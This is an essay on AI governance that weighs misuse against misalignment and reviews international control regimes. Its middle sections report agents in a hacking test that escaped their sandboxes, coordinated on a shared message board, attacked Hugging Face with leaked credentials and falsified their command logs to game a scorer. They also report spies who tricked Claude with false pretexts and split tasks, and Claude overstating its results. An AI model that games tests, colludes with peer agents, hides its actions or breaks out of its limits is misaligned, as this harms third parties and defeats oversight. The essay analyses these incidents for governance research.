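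Vetting staff helps deny AI to people who would misuse it, but it assumes that the people at the top are honest. *AI Integrity* (2026) warns that executives might be greatly tempted to build a secret loyalty into an AI, particularly after a sudden leap in what AI can do. It cites Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as examples of the risk of concentrated power without accountability.

### When the leaders are the malicious actors

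Shah's definition of misuse leaves out cases where the developer wants the harm, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* counts governments and corporations among the possible misusers. Under either definition, we need to know what would stop a leading company or government from using its own working system to take power.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson and his colleagues at the research organisation Forethought, argues that people who seize power have always needed soldiers to obey, officials to carry out orders, and workers to keep the economy running, so any of these groups can resist. If AI systems could do their jobs, a small group could take over without them. Three things would make this easier: AI systems that are loyal to a particular leader, secret loyalties that nobody can detect, and exclusive access to the AI abilities most useful in a coup.

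Suppose a coup needs 100 accomplices and each has a 10% chance of exposing it. The chance that none of them does is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. If AI reduced the number of accomplices to five, the chance would be 59%. I made up these figures, and real accomplices influence one another, but needing fewer of them helps the plotters.

Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the possible culprits because it combines strong AI, autocratic government and a surveillance state. Democracies with leading AI come second, because AI tools need so few operators that safeguards against turning the army or the intelligence services on their own people could fail. Undemocratic countries with large data centres are third, and AI companies are last. The companies have the expertise and the computing power, and some could influence hundreds of millions of users, but they lack a state's legitimacy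 and infrastructure. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the governance of AI companies "deserves a lot of scrutiny". Even if every entry belongs on the list, the order is open to question, because Amodei runs an AI company and puts a rival government first.

Those in charge can abuse AI systems that already exist. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) examines six AI systems in use in countries ranging from the United States to China. It finds that centralised systems under executive control, especially in security and military institutions, often escape formal oversight. Fragmented systems can also help authoritarians, because responsibility is spread so widely that nobody has to answer for them.

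This last case is the hardest to prevent by denying access. In the other four, the malicious person is outside the approved group or has to hide from those who run it, but here the malicious person runs it. Chip controls then keep opponents weak, secrecy hides the plan, and staff vetting can remove people who might object, so the better these controls work, the fewer people can resist.

Safeguards inside the model might help a little. One commenter replying to Shlegeris suggested that if the ordinary model refused to help with a coup, an executive would need a version without refusals, which the company could make hard to get. But this would not stop a government that legally controlled the model, or uses that look routine, such as increasing the surveillance of dissidents.

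Barak would not rely on the AI's good character either. A system working on secret government business has too little information to judge whether an order is part of a power grab, and he doesn't want AI systems deciding for themselves to leak state secrets. He wants legislatures, courts, journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong AI to monitor the people in power. An AI monitor could read classified files and then have its memory erased, and officials could not hide wrongdoing from it by producing huge numbers of documents. Barak works at OpenAI, which benefits when more people have access to AI, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

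His remedy conflicts with denial, whose supporters have a strong reply. If a model can help a few people kill millions, giving it to every citizen who might resist a tyrant also gives it to the killers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe, and that concentration leads to catastrophe only if the influence turns harmful and the usual means of correction fail. Denial is therefore much safer when the approved group has several independent members and answers to courts that can overrule it. Denial does not by itself impose these limits on the leading developers.

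A cap on how advanced an AI anyone may build deals with the problem more directly because it also applies to would-be dictators, although somebody still needs the power to enforce it. The same cap would help against misalignment. A leader who turns off monitoring to hide a plot also disables a safeguard that might have caught a misaligned system.

### Does the distinction still help?

The distinction between misalignment and misuse explains causes poorly. In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) imagines a man called Bob who buys an AI system to plan his business strategy. The system will make his business thrive, but he suspects that such systems will control everything within a few hundred years. He buys it anyway, as people buy petrol cars while worrying about climate change. Eventually the systems spend the world's resources on keeping certain businesses nominally successful. Bob knowingly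 accepted this outcome, the AI systems had the wrong goals, and the lawmakers who left the choice to Bob may simply have made a mistake. Grace thinks this is a natural way for an economy to destroy the future, and asking whose fault it was doesn't show how to prevent it.

Shah and colleagues defend the distinction on practical grounds. They sort dangers by who, if anyone, has bad intentions, because measures against a malicious person differ from measures against a malicious AI. They don't claim that their categories cover everything or never overlap. The five hard cases only partly support their argument.

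| Case | Who means harm? | Whom must a rule bind first? |
|---|---|---|
| Careless rogue state | The state | The state, or whoever would sell it chips |
| Stolen weights | The thief | The developer |
| Autonomous system set loose | The user | The company providing access, or the publisher of the weights |
| Tampered training | The saboteur | The developer and its staff |
| Malicious leader | The leader | The leader |

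If we know who means harm, we can tell whether the party under a rule will cooperate, but not always which party the rule should bind. A developer generally wants to keep its weights safe and its training honest, so standards, advice and inspections can work. A malicious leader will try to get round them, so the rule needs an enforcer the leader doesn't control.

Ngo's idea of a coalition would leave out this information. It also doesn't fit the careful company well, because when a rule could still have helped, nobody there was trying to grab power and the staff didn't know that anything was wrong with their system. Ngo is more convincing about the engineering, since a company can use good monitoring against both criminals and faulty systems.

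The distinction misleads most when people take "misuse" to mean only misuse by outsiders. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes compulsory independent tests of the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. These tests cover misalignment and much of what a terrorist might do. But testing a model cannot reveal whether its owner is planning a coup, so he proposes separate protections, such as subjecting autonomous weapons to court orders and legislation.

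## What does the evidence show about which danger is greater?

Both dangers have produced real incidents. A company's AI agents broke into another company without anyone asking them to, and spies used a commercial AI system against businesses and government agencies. Neither was a catastrophe. Researchers have also tested models and asked experts for estimates to judge how likely a catastrophe is.

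### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Its test, ExploitGym, gives an AI agent software with a known weakness, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to keep it off the internet and away from other agents. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

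Some of the tasks were impossible because of a mistake in the test: nobody could break in through the weakness they named. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were mostly those with impossible tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that agents had learned to leave one another notes in an internal service that supplied software packages. About 1,200 agents used it as a message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

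The agents' apparent motive for attacking Hugging Face was to pass the test. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they got each flag and reject any obtained by cheating. They hoped that records of other test runs at Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags.

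The agents used Hugging Face passwords and access keys that people had accidentally exposed online, along with flaws in the company's systems. They ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator control of one group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to a technical report by OpenAI.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they tended to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon took part. At least one refused after concluding that another agent's activity was malicious.

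### Was it an accident?

OpenAI calls the agents' actions unintended. Nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not know they were doing it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended. The company ran the test to learn what safeguards its models would need before release.

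The incident resembles the careful company imagined at the start. The agents pursued a passing score, which was a stand-in for the skill OpenAI wanted to measure. Controls on outsiders would not have prevented it, because no outsider was involved and nobody had stolen any weights. Most of the activity came from a research prototype OpenAI had never planned to release. The incident even fits the narrow definition of misalignment that Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind use, because many agents recognised that they were doing something wrong.

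It is less clear that OpenAI was careful. Its own report describes a series of warnings:

- In May, agents in training began leaving each other notes when they got stuck on tasks they could not complete. By 26 May some had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team had noticed.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents in an ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
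- On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the software service. It took the service offline and blocked the weaknesses it knew about.
- On 7 July it restarted its hacking tests. The next day agents got out through a different weakness.

The company says that the managers responsible for handling incidents did not realize at the time how important the message board was, and that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Someone who uses "accident" only for harm that reasonable care would not have prevented could call this negligence. Either way, the harm arose without malice, and the rules that might have prevented it apply to the developer.

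Another objection is that the conditions were artificial. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, turned off safeguards and accidentally given some of them tasks they could not complete. It argues that the protections in its products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. This is somewhat reassuring for customers, but developers also use their most capable systems internally, and OpenAI was running these agents without those protections.

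The incident was also well short of a loss of control by the conditions in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The agents had considerable hacking ability, and the flaw in the sandbox gave them an opportunity, but their propensity was only to cheat on a test. Hugging Face cut off their access, and OpenAI could still shut their systems down.

However, the agents developed some of the skills that a system trying to escape control would need. To fool the scorer, they built a tool that made their records show one command while they ran another. METR found such false records in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined, and all of them were small, obvious trials. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. In one of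 the worst exceptions, an agent proposed a malicious software change and described it misleadingly.

OpenAI limited the investigation by METR and Redwood Research to events from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message boards in May and the agents' later intrusions into OpenAI's own systems. It also did not ask them to examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how their behaviour arose in training. METR says that, apart from what its report notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. There was so much material that the investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and the agents they used were often unreliable. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called for investigators to have the kind of access that the US agency investigating transport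 accidents has.

This was the most serious of many such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic's agents have also escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more cases across the major AI companies.

### How much has AI added to misuse?

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group, which it believes is Chinese state-sponsored, was using Claude for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

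The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing their clients' defences. They also split the attack into small jobs that each looked harmless. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value as intelligence. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of this work. The operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from searching to breaking in. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings.

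AI therefore saved the group a great deal of labour, but it is less clear that it gave the group new abilities. The attackers relied mostly on standard, freely available hacking tools, and a well-funded state group could have hired more hackers. Claude also exaggerated its successes, sometimes reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic warns that less experienced groups could now carry out similar attacks. That is a reasonable inference from how much Claude did, but this group was experienced enough to build its own system for directing Claude.

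AI has added less to propaganda. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that they recruited local researchers who apparently did not know who they were working for. Much of what the centre published was these researchers' own work. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, but they seem to have used it mostly to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

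*OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes how the Iranian network invented seven Western journalists and published nearly 100 articles under their names. OpenAI found that false stories placed in established news outlets seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts. Placing a story means getting an editor to accept it, and AI helps with that mainly by making the writing easier to produce and more fluent. Some of the claimed successes come from the operators' reports to their superiors, which they had good reason to exaggerate.

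Other cases follow the same pattern. In another investigation, OpenAI found a Russian campaign that used copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. The campaign seems to have reached a fairly small audience. OpenAI also banned accounts that used its models to write phishing emails, and found no sign that the models had gone beyond well-documented public techniques. The models helped the criminals improve their grammar and fix their code faster.

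OpenAI and Anthropic can only report the misuse they notice on their own services. They cannot see what people do with a downloaded model, so their reports may leave out the most careful attackers. The reports also come from companies that sell both the models and tools for defending against them.

### What tests measure

Developers find it easier to test for the abilities a malicious user would need than for the goals of a misaligned system. Hacking tests come especially close to real misuse because the model has to carry out the break-in itself.

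ExploitGym was meant to measure this kind of ability, but it also produced the clearest evidence of misalignment so far. The agents cheated, and if they had fooled a scorer on the impossible tasks, OpenAI would have credited them with break-ins that nobody could perform. A government that used such scores to decide which models were too dangerous to release would therefore need to know whether the models had cheated.

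Most earlier evidence of bad behaviour by AI models came from invented situations, such as Anthropic's experiment in which Claude blackmailed fictional employees, so sceptics can reasonably ask whether a model would do the same in real life. In the Hugging Face case the victim was real, although the agents were taking a test at the time.

The investigators learned about the agents' motives mostly by reading their written reasoning. The agents put a lot of effort into falsifying their records of commands but little into hiding their reasoning. METR doesn't know why. One possible explanation is that OpenAI tries not to reward or punish models for what they write in their reasoning, so the agents may have had little reason to disguise it. If future systems learn to write misleading reasoning, investigators of a similar incident could learn much less about what the systems were trying to do.

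### What experts expect

A more direct way to compare the dangers is to ask people who study them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

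For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments added no new AI safeguards, then assuming that they took practical, cost-effective measures. They rated only the risks they knew about. For example, 125 claimed expertise in misaligned AI and 84 in weapons and cyberattacks.

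| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 with no new measures | Chance with practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts' estimates only weakly suggest that malicious use is more likely than misalignment to cause a catastrophe. The gap is about four percentage points, while the study's 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15% to 27.5%. The category with the highest figure, dangerous capabilities, covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether the harm comes from malicious people, misaligned systems or some other failure, so it cannot be assigned to either danger.

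The ranking by average severity is similar. On a scale from 1 to 5, dangerous capabilities, competition, and weapons and cyberattacks all scored 3.49, and concentration of power scored 3.47. False information came fifth with 3.44, so misaligned AI scored 3.44 or less. Yet the experts gave false information only a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe, well below the figure for misaligned AI. They must therefore have expected misaligned AI to do less harm than false information when neither caused a catastrophe. A government would rank false information above misaligned AI if it cared about typical harm, and below it if it cared only about the worst outcomes.

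When all the experts were asked to name the three risks that worried them most, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk. Misaligned AI was not among the top five.

The probabilities are probably less reliable than the comparison. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other people do, and each risk was rated by people who specialise in it. Experts also tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, although one tournament counted only events that killed at least 800 million people.

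The definition of catastrophe also affects the comparison, since a $100 billion loss counts the same as a million deaths. Cybercrime already costs more than $10 billion a year, so a severe enough wave of AI-enabled attacks could qualify without killing anyone. An uncorrectable AI system that took power permanently would fall into the same top category, although it would be far worse. Someone who, like the MIRI team, cares mainly about outcomes from which humanity could not recover cannot tell from these figures which danger is greater.

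The experts disagreed most about how likely a catastrophe is. They disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as misalignment, than about risks that have one, such as cybercrime. Some respondents thought that today's systems could not have goals of their own. Others expected that by 2030 AI systems would be able to carry out long attacks on critical infrastructure by themselves.

The survey also ended before the break-in at Hugging Face, which might have raised the estimates for misalignment, and before Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking skills, which might have raised the estimates for misuse.

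### What the record cannot settle

Many small cases of misuse are weak evidence about the chance of a rare disaster. Suppose companies had caught 300 groups misusing their models and none had caused mass deaths. If each case had a 1% chance of ending in disaster, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the 300 did (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So 300 cases without a disaster can't rule out a risk of just under 1% per case, which would mean nearly ten disasters, on average, over the next 1,000 cases.

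Even this calculation assumes that all the cases are alike. Propagandists and spies do not want to kill millions of people. The few people who do may not have tried to use AI yet, or may have tried without anyone noticing.

Misalignment incidents are even harder to count. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face shared a message board and persuaded one another to help, so they were not independent examples and may amount to a single incident or a few. Developers also discover incidents in which agents are clumsy or leave a trail, so a system that hid its behaviour well would not appear in the record.

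Both records reflect what AI systems could do at the time. Better systems might follow instructions more reliably, which would reduce misalignment and make misuse easier. They might also get better at cheating without being caught. The outcome depends on how well safety research keeps up with the systems' abilities, which past incidents cannot show.

### What each camp infers

People who mainly fear misalignment see the break-in as an early version of the disaster they expect. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a "major warning shot" that might be the last. They are alarmed that hundreds of agents attacked a real company for something as trivial as better test scores, and that the developer found out days later. If a more capable system pursued a more important goal and could hide its actions, its developer might not find out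 in time.

The same incident can also support the view that misuse is the greater danger. The agents had deep access to Hugging Face and used it to look for clues about a test. A hostile government with the same system could have done more harm by planting malicious code in models that other people download. The espionage campaign shows that states are already willing to use AI in this way, and OpenAI warns in its report on the break-in that attackers may start to use groups of cooperating agents.

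Those who favour resilience, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, can point to the modest results of most misuse so far. Spies still had to check Claude's work, propagandists needed editors to print their stories, and phishing emails had to get past spam filters. Fixing exposed passwords and weak software would have helped Hugging Face whether the intruders were agents or criminals. But this argument is strongest for the kinds of harm that have already happened, and the other two camps don't base their cases on those.

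## Which proposed international regimes would cover both dangers?

The evidence does not show which danger is greater, so a government has good reason to want a regime that covers both. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four courses the world could take:

- Off switch and halt. Governments jointly build the means to monitor and stop dangerous AI work. Later they probably use them to halt frontier development until developers can show that it is safe to resume.
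- US national project. The American government races to build advanced AI first and uses its lead to control AI development everywhere.
- Light touch. Governments leave most decisions to the companies, much as they do now.
- Threat of sabotage. Countries hold one another back by threatening to wreck rival projects.

They rate each course for four kinds of catastrophe. The last is harmful lock-in, in which the world gets stuck with bad rulers or values, such as a stable global dictatorship.

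| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgement of Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, favour a halt, and regard loss of control as the default outcome of building superintelligence soon. Someone who expected alignment to be easy would lower the ratings in the first column, and the halt would lose much of its advantage.

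Three different courses are rated "low" for misuse risk. A national project would guard its models closely, and the other two would slow or stop work on stronger ones. If the ratings are right, any of the three would suit a government worried only about terrorists, but only the halt would also address loss of control.

"Misuse" here mostly means terrorists and other rogue actors. Harm done by the people who control the AI counts as lock-in, and no course scores "low" on that risk. MIRI's *Summary* of the paper explains that any safe path requires coordination, which leaves fewer parties in charge of AI. It rates lock-in risk as fairly low if many countries build the off switch together, and more severe if the halt comes after one country has won a decisive lead.

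MIRI's "low" rating for misuse risk under a halt is open to doubt. MIRI reasons that the monitoring needed for a halt would also catch malicious users, but this monitoring would miss a group running a downloaded model on a few chips. Open-weight models have also become much better at hacking since MIRI made its ratings in May 2025.

### Must a halt include denial?

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) explains why stopping the training of new models but leaving existing ones alone would probably fail. Someone who worries only about misalignment might want this policy.

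Training methods keep improving, so a halt has to limit research as well as chips, but small experiments are hard to detect. About half of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed the equivalent of fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips to develop. The draft halt by Scher and colleagues would let people own the equivalent of as many as 16 without declaring them. Methods that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips, but it could make a good start using unmonitored ones.

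For now, the shortage of experts makes up for this. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, few enough for inspectors to track. Governments could also pay informers. An American programme for reporting financial fraud gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher speculates that a ban with criminal penalties would cut frontier research to 1% to 10% of its former level.

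An AI model that could do the research itself would remove the shortage. Anyone with the weights and some unmonitored chips could run as many copies as the chips allowed, and there would be no famous scientists to monitor. Scher therefore proposes not building such models and keeping any that are built from spreading. To prevent their development, an agreement might, for example, limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and set a maximum score on tests of AI research. Better security at AI companies and rules against publishing the weights would keep the models from spreading.

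The first defence may already be too late, since leading developers use AI for a growing share of their research. Scher expects that by the time an agreement took effect, AI systems would be doing a substantial part of that research, perhaps all of it. The halt would then depend heavily on the second defence, denial. He doubts companies could keep their weights from a well-resourced state.

A halt meant to prevent misalignment therefore needs much of what a regime against misuse needs, but it would not automatically restrict the same models. A model that was poor at AI research could still give excellent instructions for growing a virus. Governments that wanted to cover both dangers would have to test models for both skills before allowing anyone to publish them.

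### Tools that serve both aims

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) examines five plans for stopping or restricting AI development. Under one, governments would act only after a serious disaster. Another would stop the production of AI chips. *A Narrow Path* proposes a treaty to prevent superintelligence for two decades. *Keep the Future Human* would enforce limits on computing power through the chips themselves, and *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on sabotage and denial.

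All five regimes require substantial control over compute, and most also require secure weights and limits on open release. A halt to chip production would need the least inspection, since rival states can easily see whether a factory is running. Barnett and colleagues think it might delay dangerous AI by decades even without controls on existing chips. But it would do little to stop terrorists from using existing models on existing chips.

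The team also graded how ready each tool is. "High" means no technical obstacle remains, "medium" means the tool needs significant work, and "low" means it has no working prototype. The table gives their grades for some of the tools that would help against both dangers.

| Tool | Use against misalignment | Use against misuse | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip sales through manufacturers | Finds clusters that could train a banned model | Makes smuggling harder | High |
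| Inspecting data centres | Shows whether a banned training run is under way | Shows whether the owner has resold chips | High |
| Chips that report their own location | Reveals secret clusters | Reveals smuggled chips | Low |
| Limits on use built into chips | Block banned training | Block some harmful uses | Low |
| Security for model weights | Keeps AI researchers out of secret projects | Keeps thieves from removing the safeguards | Medium |
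| Limits on open release | Keep AI researchers out of secret projects | Keep dangerous skills from the public | High |

The grades cover only technical feasibility and leave out politics. For example, a government could ban the release of a model's weights without any new technology, but the ban would achieve little without China's cooperation.

Experts also disagree about the technology. Hendrycks and colleagues think manufacturers could add location checks to existing chips by updating their built-in software, because chips such as the H100 already have related security features. Barnett's team gives location checks its lowest grade. If Barnett's team is right, governments will have to rely on paperwork and inspectors for some time.

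*Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) is the last of three reports on chips that can prove how their owners have used them. It shows why such chips may work better against one danger than the other. Each chip would contain a small extra processor that could confirm, for example, that a training run had followed agreed safety rules. To catch tampering, inspectors would examine one in every thousand finished devices.

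The chance that inspectors find at least one of *n* tampered devices is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. A developer that wanted to break the training rules would need to tamper with a great many devices. Inspectors would almost certainly find one if there were 10,000, and would have a 63% chance even if there were 1,000. But a thief who wanted to copy a powerful model out of the protected system might need only one device, and the chance of catching it at this stage is 0.1%. There would be other checks, such as cameras in the factory and random assignment of devices to customers, but guarantees of this kind are much better suited to policing large training runs than to preventing a single theft.

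### An international monopoly

In 1946 a group of experts advised the US government on how to keep countries from building atomic bombs in secret. In the Acheson-Lilienthal report, they unanimously rejected any system that relied on inspection. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that the experts' reasons were partly political, since they expected rival nations to argue endlessly about which uses of nuclear science were acceptable until the agreement collapsed. The report instead recommended that an international body control all uranium and thorium, starting with the mines, but the plan failed.

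The physicist Niels Bohr hoped for an "open world", in which the United States would share its nuclear knowledge and other countries would give up secrecy. He thought that without secrets, no country would have reason to suspect another of arming. Emery-Xu and colleagues see some of this hope in early open AI research. But openness between governments does not stop an individual from using the shared knowledge to kill people. A monopoly is meant to end the rivalry between countries without giving everyone the technology.

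*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) applies the idea to AI. One international facility would have the exclusive right to develop advanced models, with a moratorium on all other advanced development.

Emery-Xu's group expect a monopoly to need less intrusive monitoring than a cap. Under a cap, two countries could own identical data centres while only one was breaking the rules, so inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing. Under a monopoly, inspectors would only need to check whether anyone else had enough chips to build a competing system. This advantage would shrink if countries needed huge data centres just to run ordinary AI services. A large stock of chips outside the monopoly would then not be evidence of a competing system, and inspectors would again have to check how the chips were being used.

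A monopoly would remove one cause of accidents, the pressure to skip safety tests to keep up with rivals. It would also make limits on development easier to impose, because there would be only one project to limit. But its staff would still have trouble telling whether a system was misaligned, and if they made a mistake, there might be no second project using different methods to notice it.

The monopoly would protect the newest models from terrorists, but the danger may come from older ones. Emery-Xu's group warn that if even modest AI can help rogue actors make biological weapons, a monopoly at the frontier will not be enough and some form of global verification will be needed. Helen Toner's point about fixed capabilities applies here too, since each year more people could reach the dangerous level on their own, however far ahead the monopoly was.

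#### Who would control the monopoly?

The international body might seize power, or a few countries might capture it and shut out the rest. Poorer countries would have particular reason to worry. Emery-Xu's group suggest some safeguards:

- Major powers could hold electronic "keys", so that no training run could start unless all of them agreed.
- The facility could stand somewhere vulnerable, so that any major power could destroy it with ordinary weapons.
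- The body might have no army, just as a scientific agency with a nuclear warhead would have no missile to carry it.

Having no army is a weaker safeguard for an organisation that holds advanced AI than for one that holds warheads. Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as a way to speed up every kind of military innovation, so an organisation that had it might soon be able to design the weapons it lacked. The keys look more promising, because the people running the project could not override a refusal. However, the keys control only new training, so a group that captured the project could still misuse the models it had already built.

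Few governments seem interested in an international monopoly on advanced AI. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) finds no political appetite even for an AI agency as elaborate as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites but does not own them. The United Nations Secretary-General was enthusiastic about an agency at first, but the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024 did not mention one. A monopoly would need much more political support. Emery-Xu's group think one might instead emerge by itself if the cost of leading AI development kept growing. It would belong to whichever company or country had won, and would have none of the safeguards of an international monopoly.

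### Sabotage between great powers, denial for everyone else

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors and having great powers deter each other with threats of sabotage. If one country tried to dominate the others with AI, they would sabotage its project. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side dares to attack.

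The threats would escalate in steps. Spies would first learn what the rival was doing. Hackers or bribed employees might then secretly sabotage the training so that the finished model performed worse than its makers expected. If that failed, the attackers could openly disable a data centre's cooling or the power station that supplied it. Missile strikes would come later, along with threats against targets unrelated to AI.

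Hendrycks and his co-authors think this situation already exists, because large data centres are so hard to protect. Putting one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still get in. To keep the standoff stable, they propose that countries agree to leave data centres unfortified, build them far from cities, and spare those that only run consumer services.

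#### Would threats prevent an accident that nobody intends?

One argument is that a country has as much to fear from a rival that loses control of its AI as from one that keeps control and uses it. Either outcome threatens the country's survival, so it has a reason to stop the rival's project whatever the rival intends.

The main concern in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. The paper predicts that a recursion run at full speed would end in a loss of control. Yet a government afraid of losing the race might accept a risk of 10% or more. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton thought the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere was three in a million. The threat of sabotage could change the government's decision, since it would have little reason to take such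 a terrible risk if rivals would destroy the project before it succeeded.

A threat can therefore discourage a government from starting a reckless project. It does much less to deter a careful company, which doesn't think its work is reckless. Spies could read the staff's messages, but the messages would not reveal a misaligned system if the staff didn't know they had one. OpenAI noticed the break-in at Hugging Face six days after the attack had ended, and a foreign intelligence agency would have had to notice it sooner. The threat might even discourage companies from reporting narrow escapes, because a report would give their country's rivals a reason to attack.

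MIRI makes the related criticism that countries might stop racing for military dominance but still build advanced AI to make money. Some of those systems could be capable enough to escape control, and a rival that tolerated ordinary commercial projects would allow them too.

The two halves of the strategy also conflict. Barnett and Scher point out that security at AI companies would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival states to observe and sabotage the companies' work. A company that protected its weights from every thief would make the threat of sabotage less credible. They add that the standoff depends on training that requires many thousands of chips in visible places. If developers learned to train strong models with far fewer chips, rivals might not know what to attack.

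Critics also worry about war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how an AI race could lead to war, and its account, though not limited to sabotage, fits sabotage well. Nobody can count AI abilities the way inspectors count missiles, so two governments may each believe they are ahead. A country whose systems a rival has secretly hacked may enter a crisis without knowing how weak it is. Even an unfounded fear of being overtaken could make leaders quick to strike.

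Hendrycks and his co-authors do not want the standoff to last for decades. They hope that countries will accept inspections to avoid being attacked by mistake. AI systems might do the inspecting and report only whether a site complied, so that no foreign official learned its secrets. They reject a voluntary halt because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid and would ignore an unenforced treaty. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes enforcement through inspections and, as a last resort, military strikes. The two plans agree about force more than their authors' criticisms suggest, but they differ over whether governments should first settle what is forbidden. This difference matters a great deal for accidents, because a written limit also binds a company that believes it is being careful.

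### Four institutions that support one another

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, takes a more gradual approach based on existing nuclear energy institutions. He describes four institutions, each of which could start small.

The first is regulation inside each country. A company planning a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP would have to give the government a risk assessment beforehand, and eventually might need permission. Independent experts would test the model before release, and auditors would check data centres for secret runs. Belfield would let frontier training continue under supervision. The threshold is a hundred times higher than the level at which the MIRI draft would ban training, and it would rise over time.

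The second is an International AI Agency. Like the IAEA, it would set standards, monitor whether countries followed them, and help members benefit from the technology.

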